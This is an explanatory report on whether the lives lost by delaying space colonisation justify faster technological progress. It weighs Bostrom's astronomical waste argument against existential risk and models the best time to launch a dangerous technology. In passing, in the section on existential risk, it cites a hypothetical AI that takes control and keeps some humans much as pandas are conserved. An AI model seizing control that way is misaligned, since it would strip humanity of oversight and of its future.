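# Does the cost of delaying space colonisation justify speeding up technology?

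## What the argument claims and the ideas it needs

If the stars could support vast numbers of good lives, is each year before we reach them a loss so great that we should hurry? This question belongs to moral philosophy and to macrostrategy, a small field that studies the choices that most affect humanity's long-run future. It also bears on ordinary decisions about science and the economy, since we would reach the stars sooner through faster technological progress.

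In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that the right response to the lives forgone by delaying space colonisation is to make technology safer, not faster. Every second that the stars' energy goes unused forgoes more than ten trillion worthwhile lives, on his most cautious estimate. But a civilisation that destroys itself first will never colonise space. Because galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might shift the date of colonisation by years or decades, even a small improvement in the odds of getting there is worth more than arriving earlier.

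More than twenty years later people still dispute both steps, and Bostrom himself has since argued for speed on different grounds.

The first idea the argument needs is opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by not putting a resource to its best use. An empty flat costs its owner the rent, even though no money leaves the owner's account. Bostrom applies this idea to the universe, where suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". A landlord who finds a tenant in June cannot go back and collect rent for May, and energy that a star has radiated into empty space is likewise gone. A late start therefore prevents the lives that energy could have supported, rather than just postponing them.

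Nobody knows whether humanity will settle space, so the argument also needs a way to handle uncertainty. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people then counts as much as saving ten for certain. Few people object when insurers reason this way. The method is more controversial when an outcome is astronomically valuable but very unlikely, because that outcome can still far outweigh all the others in the calculation.

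### Whose lives count

No one alive suffers when a distant star's light goes unused. To call that a loss, one has to think it is good for there to be more happy people, and not only for existing people to be happy. This is the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, including that of people who exist only because of our choices. On this view, a planet with ten billion happy people is better than one with five billion equally happy people.

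Bostrom also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He thinks this is a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to travel between galaxies could presumably give its members at least decent lives. If their lives would not be worth living, the argument would favour delay. He also sets aside pure time preference, the practice of valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later, though he thinks a little of it would not change his conclusion.

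The main rival to the total view is the person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so there is no general moral reason to create extra happy people. On this view, a couple who could have a happy child and decide against it have harmed nobody and neglected no duty. The two views disagree most about extinction, because only the total view counts the lives that would have followed as part of the loss. On the person-affecting view, the loss is the years that people alive at the time would otherwise have lived. Bostrom places that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, unless those people would have lived very much longer than anyone does now.

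It is hard to say who will "exist anyway", because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people come into existence. Beckstead's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014) includes a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit based on this fact. A community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves people a much lower quality of life for many centuries after that. Those later people have lives worth having, and they would never have been born if the community had conserved, so depletion has made none of them worse off. Hardly anyone can believe that depletion is therefore fine, so a defender of the person-affecting view has to explain what is wrong with depletion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on the importance of the far future, thinks the objections to the view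 are fatal, but many people still hold it, often without having a name for it.

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. For example, a longtermist choosing where to bury nuclear waste would give real weight to people who might dig there in ten thousand years. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more demanding view, which consists of two theses. The axiological thesis is that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our options are, and the deontic thesis is that they are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. Someone could accept the axiological thesis but reject the deontic one because they think rights or promises limit what we may do for the sake of the far future.

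Longtermism does not imply the total view or enthusiasm for space travel. A person can be neutral about how many future people there are and still care a great deal about how well they live, which is the natural reaction to Parfit's puzzle. Longtermism also does not settle whether to speed up technology, since most of the disagreement over delay is among longtermists.

Longtermists tend to fear existential risk most, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be a clear example, but the definition also covers futures in which people survive. In an interview with Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples: a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that people live as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves no way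 out. MacAskill and Guive Assadi add another in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans around much as we conserve giant pandas.

Because the definition requires the loss to be permanent, it does not count a collapse that set civilisation back a thousand years and ended in full recovery as an existential catastrophe. Such a collapse would be a horror for those who lived through it, but it would be a delay. Supporters and critics of the haste argument disagree about how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a delay.

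### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Whether developing technology faster makes humanity safer depends on the kind of danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a comparison that separates the kinds well. He applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it works for any dangerous new technology.

A patient has severe heart disease and is considering a bypass operation. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack. This chance per unit of time is called a hazard rate. For humanity, the hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far. The patient's total risk grows the longer the disease goes untreated. Similarly, state risk is the risk that humanity accumulates for as long as it remains in a given condition. The patient could also die during surgery,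 but faces that risk only once. Transition risk is the risk that humanity incurs once, when it introduces a new technology.

Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. "Step risk" is another name for transition risk. The entry's example of a state risk is asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals are also a state risk, since each further year of holding them gives someone more time to use them.

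State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon. Transition risk alone doesn't favour going sooner or later. For example, a patient with a failing heart who has surgery a month earlier may well have the same surgeon and the same odds. Waiting makes the operation safer only if a better surgeon will become available, and the patient's heart keeps getting worse in the meantime.

A low hazard rate also doesn't guarantee safety, because a small yearly risk that lasts a thousand years can easily add up to more than a serious one that lasts ten. Humanity's chance of survival depends on the risk over its whole future, so a policy that raises the risk over the next decade might still improve that chance.

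The entry suggests that natural risks are mostly state risks and man-made ones mostly transition risks, and that since the man-made ones are far larger, most of the danger must lie in transitions. This seems too simple, because nuclear weapons are man-made and their danger accumulates over time. If much of the present danger is like that, staying at our current level of technology would not keep us safe, and the case for slowing down is harder to make.

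### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom introduced the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay. His subtitle is "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and the waste he describes is happening now, while humanity is alive and well but has not yet colonised space.

Many later writers instead use "astronomical waste" to mean what would be lost if humanity died out or otherwise never made good use of space. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* collects a few examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact", and Siebe Rozendal in 2019 simply called extinction an "astronomical waste". Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, uses the name for an argument that starts from the enormous expected size of humanity's future influence and concludes that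 what is best to do depends primarily on how our actions reduce existential risk. None of its premises mentions delay. LessWrong's *Astronomical waste*, from another forum for these debates, defines the term as the opportunities we lose "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean either colonizing it later or never colonizing it.

People use "astronomical waste" for both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, probably because Bostrom's paper has a title about delay and a conclusion about risk, and those who cite it for the conclusion also borrow the title. This can cause confusion because the two losses call for different responses. The loss from delay is a reason to hurry, while the loss from extinction is, at least on Bostrom's account, a reason to take as much time as safety requires. Two people could therefore agree that astronomical waste is the most important problem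 in the world and disagree about whether to speed up technology.

The EA Forum entry suggests "astronomical stakes", the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015, as a name for the broader idea. From here on, this report uses "astronomical waste" only in Bostrom's original sense, meaning the value lost because the resources of space go unused while humanity delays settling it. The report uses the word "extinction" when it means extinction.

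### Five positions and three questions

There are five positions to consider, in this order:

1. Haste: each year of delay forgoes so many good lives that we should advance technology as fast as we can.
2. Safety first: never settling space would lose far more than settling it late, so reducing existential risk comes before speed.
3. Growth as a route to safety: dangerous technologies already exist, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that economic and technological growth can lower the total risk, both by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety.
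4. Speed for people now alive: advanced technology might save people who will otherwise die of age and disease, which gives them reason to accept considerable risk to get it soon.
5. What expands: the kind of civilisation that spreads through space matters more than the date on which it sets out, and improving its values and institutions may do as much good as preventing catastrophe.

Bostrom set out three of these arguments. He presented the case for haste in order to rebut it, argued for safety himself, and in 2026 argued for speed on behalf of the living. This does not necessarily mean he changed his mind. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper, adopts the person-affecting view and sets aside the interests of possible future generations, and he warns in a note that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timeline would have to weigh factors he has left out. He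 had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should give speed more weight. The case for the living also differs from the others in that it would hold even if there were nowhere in space to colonise.

The advocates of safety and of growth, by contrast, can share a goal. Bostrom's rule of thumb for the safety-first position, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. An economist could fully accept maxipok and still press for growth, because the two sides disagree about how growth affects that probability. MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok because they think that futures which avoid existential catastrophe can differ enormously in value, and that some of what we do now will affect which one we get.

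These positions differ mainly on three questions, and the first is how much value a year of delay loses. The absolute loss is vast by every estimate, but weighing delay against risk depends on the share of all attainable value that is lost. That share depends on how quickly stars burn out and how quickly the reachable universe shrinks. The reachable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever get to. If a year of delay loses a large share of attainable value, speeding up technology could still be justified.

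Faster progress may also bring humanity's end closer. Ord defines an advancement as a shift of the whole course of progress earlier by a fixed amount of time. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he shows that the value of an advancement depends on what eventually ends humanity. Faster progress would not change when the sun burns out, but it would bring forward a weapon that someone is bound to invent at a certain stage of science. Ord does not claim to know which sort of ending is more likely. One way around the problem is differential progress, which means speeding up protective technologies and institutions relative to dangerous ones, for example by developing better vaccines before more dangerous pathogens. This supports speeding up some technologies rather than all of them.

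The last question is whether value and probability can be added up on this scale. Bostrom's trillions of lives count in full only if twice as many good lives are about twice as good, however many there are already, and if a small chance of an immense good is worth that good multiplied by its probability. Some people think instead that value has an upper limit and that a peaceful, happy Earth with a hundred billion people would already achieve most of that value, so they see little loss in leaving other galaxies empty.

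## The case for haste from the lives that delay forgoes

Bostrom rejected a much larger figure before settling on his estimate of ten trillion lives lost per second. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, put the cost of delay at about 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes per century in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). His paper and Bostrom's opened the same online symposium in June 2002, as Walker (2002) announced in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, and together they contain most of the case for haste.

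### Lives counted in starlight

Ćirković begins with an imaginary civilisation whose astronomers believe that new galaxies will keep coming within reach forever, so nobody sees any reason to rush into space. Then they discover that the expansion of their universe is speeding up. Most galaxies will eventually pass out of reach, and the energy left to the civilisation is vast but finite. If it wants as much conscious life as possible, it now matters when it starts colonising space. Astronomers on Earth had made much the same discovery by observing distant supernovae a few years before Ćirković wrote.

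Ćirković's estimate covers the Local Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom calls the Virgo Supercluster. Its stars shine several times as brightly as 10¹² suns, but Ćirković uses 10¹² to be cautious. Physics sets a minimum energy for processing each bit, and the minimum is lower for colder computers. He assumes computers about as cold as the radiation that fills empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, a century of the supercluster's starlight could process 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He supposes that a civilisation would manage to use a tenth of this. He then divides by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being, and gets 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives.

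He also assumes that nobody else in the supercluster is already using the stars, and that settlement would follow the same course whenever it began. A century's delay then wastes exactly the energy the stars release in that century.

Bostrom objects that this is a poor lower bound because, he says, it assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost energy to productive use, and no known technology comes remotely close to that. He overstates this slightly, since Ćirković assumed a tenth of the theoretical maximum, but even that was far beyond any machine anyone had designed.

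The amount of computing assumed for each life is doubtful too. Knowing how complex a person is doesn't tell you how much computing it would take to run that person for eighty years. Ćirković places any estimate of the lives lost to delay on the very fringe of scientific speculation. He nonetheless thinks his own is too low, partly because a civilisation that has not yet spread through space is easier to destroy, so waiting also lowers its chance of survival.

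### Bostrom's two calculations

Bostrom wanted a figure that relied only on technologies for which someone had already made a strong case. He takes the supercluster to have about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer running on the output of one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. So:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds at once

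If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom's figure is half a billion times smaller than Ćirković's for two reasons. If one bit counts as one operation, Ćirković gets about 150,000 times more computing out of the same stars. He also assumes that a life takes only 10²³ bits, whereas one of Bostrom's minds would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations over a century, some 3,000 times more.

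This estimate assumes that a computer could house a person. For readers who doubt that, Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth today, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at once. Dividing by the seconds in a century gives over 10¹³ lives per second of delay, which is the usually quoted figure of ten trillion.

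Astronomers can estimate the number of stars, but the other inputs are more speculative. The 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about star-powered computers, and presupposes the kind of molecular machinery that the engineer Eric Drexler had described but nobody had built. The figure for the brain is one estimate among several. Ten billion people per star is a supposition, since nobody has found a second planet where people could live unaided.

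Because each result comes from multiplying and dividing, an error in one input passes straight through to the answer:

| Estimate | Lives forgone per century | Lives forgone per second | Per second, if one input is too generous by a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ćirković, starlight | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | about 10³⁷ | about 10³¹ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | 10³⁸ | about 10²⁹ | about 10²³ |
| Bostrom, biological people | 10²³ | over 10¹³ | over 10⁷ |

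Even if only one star in a million could support ten billion people, each second of delay would forgo more than ten million lives, compared with the roughly four babies born per second today. This is why Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. He is right if there is one error of this size, but a second would cut the biological figure to a few dozen lives per second, and the loss would start to look ordinary next to the current birth rate.

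A bigger worry is that one of the inputs might be zero. If nobody can ever travel between stars, delay loses nothing. But doubt about star travel only makes the expected loss smaller, and a one-in-a-million chance that settlement is possible divides it by a million, just as a factor of a million in the table would. A sceptic who thinks the expected loss is zero must either be certain that settlement is impossible or reject the use of expected value for tiny chances.

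Bostrom could also have made the numbers larger by counting beyond the supercluster, which is a small part of what humanity might reach. He stops there because the more distant a region is, the more likely it is that another civilisation will have reached it first.

### What a second is worth

These figures support haste if someone can change the date of settlement. An advance that brought settlement forward by even one second would add more than ten trillion lives on the biological figure. Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match that.

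Suppose that ten million people do all of the world's research, and that each year of their work brings settlement a year closer. The average researcher then brings it about three seconds closer each year, which adds more than thirty trillion lives. Even if the biological figure is a million times too high, the researcher still adds thirty million lives a year. A doctor who saved one life a day for forty years would save fewer than fifteen thousand people. On these numbers, it is hard to see why anyone who could help with the research should do anything else.

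The example assumes that a second saved today will still be saved when the ships leave, which might not be true. If the engines will be ready long before humanity has the political will to use them, better engines save no time. Bostrom includes economic growth among the things that might speed up settlement, because richer societies can do more research, but growth has the same problem. An advocate of haste has to find what is delaying settlement. But with stakes this large, even a slim chance of finding it seems worth a great deal of effort.

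### Who should count this as a loss

Ćirković offers very little moral argument. He expects advanced civilisations to maximise their total number of "observer-moments", the moments of existence of conscious beings, so that a long life counts for more than a short one. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of the paper, he states this as a conjecture and calls it highly uncertain. Even if he is right about what civilisations want, that is not a reason to want it.

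Bostrom supplies the missing reason. His argument assumes that the lives would be worth living and that our way of valuing outcomes meets two conditions. It must be aggregative, meaning that it doesn't count one person's welfare for less just because many other happy people exist, and it must have no pure time preference.

Utilitarians typically accept both conditions, but so can many other people. Someone might think that a good life consists of close relationships, a noble character and the appreciation of beauty, and has little to do with pleasure. On that view, losing ten trillion good lives is as great a loss as it is for a utilitarian, so the calculation doesn't change.

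Bostrom would accept a little pure time preference, and he thinks the first condition need not hold strictly either. Someone might value variety as well as welfare. A civilisation of 10²³ people may already contain nearly every kind of life worth having, so the next trillion people would add hardly any variety. They would still add welfare, and if welfare is a significant part of what this person values, the loss from delay remains enormous.

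Bostrom writes that non-utilitarians who meet his conditions also "should strongly oppose astronomical waste". Those conditions do commit them to regarding delay as a huge loss of value, but not to opposing it. As with strong longtermism, a person can accept the claim about value and reject the one about duty. Utilitarians can't do this, because they think that we should always do whatever brings about the most good.

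### Who argues for speed today

Plenty of people want faster technological progress, but most of them do not base their case on wasted starlight.

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers, economists and entrepreneurs who want to understand how material progress happens and how to get more of it. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max Daniel (2021), a longtermist, says its members worry most about stagnation. Science seems to be slowing down and new ideas are getting harder to find, so they fear that the kind of progress that began with the Industrial Revolution, and did so much for human wellbeing, could end.

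Jason Crawford, who writes about progress and replied to Daniel's post, thought this a good description. He said he had no settled view on the philosophy, but was more interested in actual lives than potential ones and didn't like the idea of people today suffering for the sake of theoretical people. He was also wary of multiplying very small numbers by very large ones and reasoning from the product. Anyone who shares these two doubts will find the argument from waste largely unpersuasive, even if they want faster progress.

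The economist Tyler Cowen sounds closer to Bostrom. His book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he summarises in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), argues that we should maximise sustainable economic growth while respecting absolute human rights. He says almost everyone is better off in a much richer society, so we can call that outcome better without endless disputes about whose gains outweigh whose losses. Small differences in growth also compound, so if the American economy had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, Americans would have had the living standards of Mexico by the end. Like Bostrom, Cowen thinks people's wellbeing should not count for less just because they live in the future, and he values truth, beauty and justice as well as happiness.

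But Cowen expects humanity to stay on Earth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, recorded in 2018, he guessed that Earth would have about ten billion people for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Later, in Patel's *Tyler Cowen*, he recalled a half-joking estimate that we had 700 or 800 years left, with war the likely end. Ten billion people at a time, each living eighty years, makes a hundred billion lives over 800 years. On Bostrom's biological figure, a delay of less than a hundredth of a second forgoes that many.

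Cowen's case for growth depends on this short horizon. He told Patel that the horizon must be neither too long nor too short, because someone who expects civilisation to last extremely long will care only about safety and not about growth. He described the same problem at a seminar of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. He suggested to Patel that a "space optimist" could escape the obsession with safety by becoming obsessed with settling galaxies instead. Bostrom is a counterexample, since he takes settling galaxies seriously and thinks that this makes safety matter even more.

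Cowen isn't a space optimist. He thinks the speed of light and the difficulty of travel are binding constraints, and he jokes that he will go to Mars once they fill up Nevada. He also dislikes the form of the argument, which reminds him of Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), also for Cato Unbound, he says he would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, a bet that someone who simply maximised expected value would accept.

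The argument from prosperity is strongest if our future is fairly short, while the argument from waste needs a future long enough to settle the stars. An exchange between Crawford and Daniel helps explain why. Crawford objected that the rate of growth is what matters, rather than a fixed number of years gained. Daniel replied that this depends on how long civilisation lasts. Over 500 years, growth of 3 per cent a year gives about 21 doublings, compared with 14 at 2 per cent, and leaves people roughly a hundred times richer than the slower rate would. If civilisation then ends, the faster growth mattered a great deal. But no economy can keep doubling at such rates for many thousands of years, because the energy within reach is limited, and so is the value anyone can get from it. In a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, growing faster now mainly means reaching those limits a little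 earlier.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, does favour expansion into space. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the company Extropic, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are products of this tendency. Their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. They want intelligence to spread beyond the solar system, where most of the free energy is, and expect that it will have to leave biological bodies behind to do so.

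The reasoning here is very different from Bostrom's complaint about empty rooms, though the two may sound alike. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains no count of forgone lives. It describes turning free energy into entropy faster as thermodynamically "more optimal", but a star shining on nothing already does this without our help. Jezos and bayeslord also talk about converting energy into "utility", which would make an unused star a loss, but they don't explain whose utility they mean or why we should want more of it.

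A tendency of the universe also gives us no reason to help it along. One reader's reply to the notes illustrates this with a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Much of the rest of the notes defends free markets against regulation and central control, and someone could accept all of that without caring about space.

Elon Musk shared Bostrom's paper in 2022 with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", as the Deccan Herald reported in 2025, but the loss he fears is extinction rather than the lives that delay forgoes. He describes a colony on Mars as life insurance for life as a whole, and he wants to hurry so that it is self-sufficient before a nuclear war or a meteor strike on Earth.

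None of these advocates is a longtermist philosopher who defends haste solely because of the waste. Ćirković comes closest, but he is an astronomer. He warns that an "overly conservative approach" to settling space may deprive humanity of a substantial fraction of all the observer-moments it could have had, and might have done so already. But he doesn't compare the 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives with all those that would remain after a century's delay, so the figure doesn't show what fraction would be lost. He also doesn't ask how much extra danger we should accept to start sooner. Bostrom considered that question immediately after presenting his own figures, and concluded that we should accept almost none.

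## The case for putting safety before speed

If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, it would lose a billionth of what it could have had by starting a year late, but everything by destroying itself before it started. Bostrom uses this comparison to turn the argument for haste into an argument for safety. Extinction would prevent all the lives that a delay would prevent, and all those that would have come afterwards.

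A higher estimate of how many people could live in space doesn't strengthen the case for haste over safety. If an average star could support a thousand times as many people as Bostrom supposed, a second's delay and extinction would each forgo a thousand times as many lives. The number of people therefore cancels out of the comparison, which depends on how long the future could last.

### How much delay a percentage point is worth

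Let T be the number of years for which humanity could use the resources of space, and suppose that it would use them at a steady rate. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of all attainable value. If humanity will otherwise almost certainly survive, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by an amount p gains a share p. The extra safety exactly repays the delay when:

d = p × T

With T at a billion years and p at one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years rather than one billion. No one could realistically cause or prevent a delay close to that long.

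The result depends heavily on T:

| Length of the usable future | Cut in risk that repays one year of delay | Delay that one percentage point repays |
|---|---|---|
| 800 years | 1 in 800 | 8 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in a million | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in a billion | 10 million years |
| 5 billion years | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

The horizon in the top row is close to Tyler Cowen's half-joking guess about how long civilisation has left. Bad policy could set an economy back by eight years, so growth and safety matter about equally over that horizon, but not over Bostrom's much longer one.

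In the earlier example, each of the ten million researchers brought settlement about three seconds closer with a year's work, which seemed a magnificent achievement. If they had all worked on preventing catastrophe instead, and together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would have lowered it by one in a billion. At this exchange rate, that is worth a year of delay, about ten million times as much as three seconds. Even if safety work is so hard that together they lower the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each still does about ten thousand times as much good as by speeding up settlement.

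The formula overstates the case for speed if humanity's survival is in serious doubt. If the odds of survival are even, there is a 50% chance that nobody will be around to benefit from an early start, so the expected loss from a year's delay is half what it would be if survival were certain. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point still adds a full 1% of the value of a future in which humanity survives, so it would make up for about 20 million years of delay.

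Bostrom's exchange rate overstates the value of safety if the danger never goes away. Suppose humanity gets through this century but then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction every year, forever. It can then expect to last about a thousand more years, and removing a percentage point of risk today is worth a delay of only ten years. So the more pessimistic someone is about the distant future, the weaker their reason to put safety first now. The exchange rate holds only if the danger eventually falls to almost nothing. Settling space might make that happen, since a civilisation spread over many stars is harder to destroy, but it would protect only against dangers that can't also travel between stars.

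### When timing wins

Bostrom also makes a stronger claim, that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. This can't be right, because a given change in probability is worth only a finite delay. Suppose a safety review delays settlement by ten years and lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. If T is a billion years, the delay loses ten billionths of the future and the review saves one billionth, so we should skip the review. In general, a safety measure isn't worth the delay if it lowers risk by less than about 1/T for each year of delay.

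Nobody can measure the risk of extinction to anything like one part in a billion, so any plausible argument that a delay would make us safer almost certainly involves an effect far above the threshold. But many delays have nothing to do with safety. If a planning dispute holds up a telescope for a year, and we have no reason to think the telescope makes catastrophe more or less likely, the case for haste still applies.

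Putting safety first is different from going slowly. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* counts a permanent halt in technology as an existential disaster, because humanity would never come close to its potential. He thinks the greatest dangers of the next century or two come from advanced technology, but that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster.

### Maxipok

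Bostrom first stated maxipok in the same 2002 paper, where he called any outcome that avoids existential disaster "okay". He thought the probability of an okay outcome left a lot of room for improvement. His subjective judgement was that putting the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent would be misguided. At the rate given above, eliminating a 25 per cent risk would justify a delay of 250 million years.

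Maxipok sounds like maximin, a more familiar rule for choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom explains that maximin is useless here because every action leaves some chance of human extinction. For instance, a collapse in the structure of empty space might have begun a billion years ago in a distant galaxy and be about to reach us. Since extinction is the worst outcome of every action, maximin favours whatever would be best if extinction were coming, which means enjoying the time left. Maxipok takes the probability of extinction into account, so it can still favour actions that reduce it.

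Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because there are moral objectives besides preventing global disaster. He wants it to help people set priorities. Existential risks don't yet hurt anyone, so working on them feels less rewarding than working on other good causes, and he worries that people will choose those causes for that reason.

A rule of thumb can be useful despite a few counterexamples, such as the ten-year safety review, but not if it regularly leads to bad decisions. Maxipok ignores the date of settlement, and the exchange rate suggests that this will rarely matter. A more serious problem is that it treats all okay outcomes alike, which MacAskill and Assadi criticise in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

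### How long to wait

If one more year of caution always makes a dangerous technology a little safer, someone who cares only about that technology's own risk would never launch it. The reasons to launch it eventually are that other dangers continue in the meantime and stars keep burning out.

A simple model helps here. Suppose that humanity has to introduce one dangerous technology before it can settle space. If the launch succeeds, all the other dangers end and settlement begins. If it fails, humanity loses everything. Three quantities then decide the best time to launch:

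- r(t) is the transition risk if humanity launches after waiting t years.
- h is the background hazard rate, the yearly probability that something else destroys humanity first.
- e is the share of attainable value that disappears with each year of delay, which is a question for cosmology.

To get the expected value of launching at time t, as a share of everything humanity could have had, multiply the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the share of resources still left:

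exp(−ht) × (1 − r(t)) × exp(−et)

Waiting another year shrinks the first and last of these factors and raises the middle one. It is worth waiting for as long as the middle factor grows faster than the other two shrink. If safety improvements get smaller over time, the best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal:

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = h + e

Here r′(t) is the rate at which the transition risk changes, which is negative while the risk falls. The left side is the proportional improvement in the chance of a successful launch from one more year of work, and the right side is the proportional loss from one more year of waiting.

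Suppose, purely for illustration, that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that safety work reduces this risk by about a tenth each year, so r(t) = 0.2 × exp(−0.1t). Suppose also that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of attainable value, so e is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If there is no background risk, the best wait is about 184 years. By then the transition risk has fallen to two in a billion, and another year of work would save less value than would be lost by waiting another year to use the stars' energy.

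If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is only about 30 years. The table shows humanity's overall chance of success at that level of risk.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
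| 184 | almost nil | 83.2% | 83.2% |

A civilisation that waits 184 years because it has forgotten about nuclear war does only slightly better than one that launches immediately. Background risk limits the wait, and wasted starlight has almost nothing to do with it. Even a background risk as low as 0.1 per cent a year is five million times larger than e. If we ignore starlight altogether and simply maximise the chance of success, as maxipok recommends, the condition becomes:

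−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = h

With the same 0.1 per cent background risk, the best wait is still about 30 years. Including the starlight shortens it by roughly one minute.

For someone who puts safety first, the best reason to hurry is that waiting is dangerous, rather than astronomical waste, the main reason in the debate Bostrom started. A higher background risk strengthens the case for hurrying. In this example, the best wait falls to about eight years if that risk is 1 per cent a year. If it is 2.5 per cent or more, humanity should launch immediately and accept the 20 per cent risk.

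In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the background risks of remaining in our present situation, or "state risks", to be low compared with the risk of introducing advanced AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post about the book, identifies this as a big reason why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. The post raises the "Great Filter" as a reason for doubt. The filter is whatever prevents most lifeless planets from ever producing a civilisation that spreads across the stars, which would explain why we see no sign of one. If the filter is still ahead of us, our future is more dangerous than it looks. That would favour a shorter wait only if the filter is a background danger, because if it is the introduction of advanced AI itself, we should be more careful about launching it.

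The model also explains why people can agree about a technology and still disagree about when to launch it. In Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies a wait of only about eight months. His assumptions about the technology are nearly the same as those in the illustration, but he asks what would be best for people now alive, who die of age and disease at a rate he sets at about 2.5 per cent a year. For them, that death rate has the same effect as a high background risk. He had also planned to ask what timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that he says "might never get done".

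A government might be impatient for similar reasons. Suppose a country thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, while humanity faces a background risk of only 0.1 per cent. If the transition risk falls at the rate in the illustration, the country's own interests favour launching once that risk is down to about 9 per cent, whereas humanity should wait until it is about 1 per cent. This impatience would make safety research less useful than it should be. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent, the country launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and launched at about 9 per cent, so the technique makes the launch much earlier but only slightly safer. It could even make the launch more dangerous, if other countries would have used those five years to persuade this one to wait until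 the risk was down to 1 per cent. Safety-first advocates therefore need some way to stop the most frightened or ambitious government from choosing the date for everyone.

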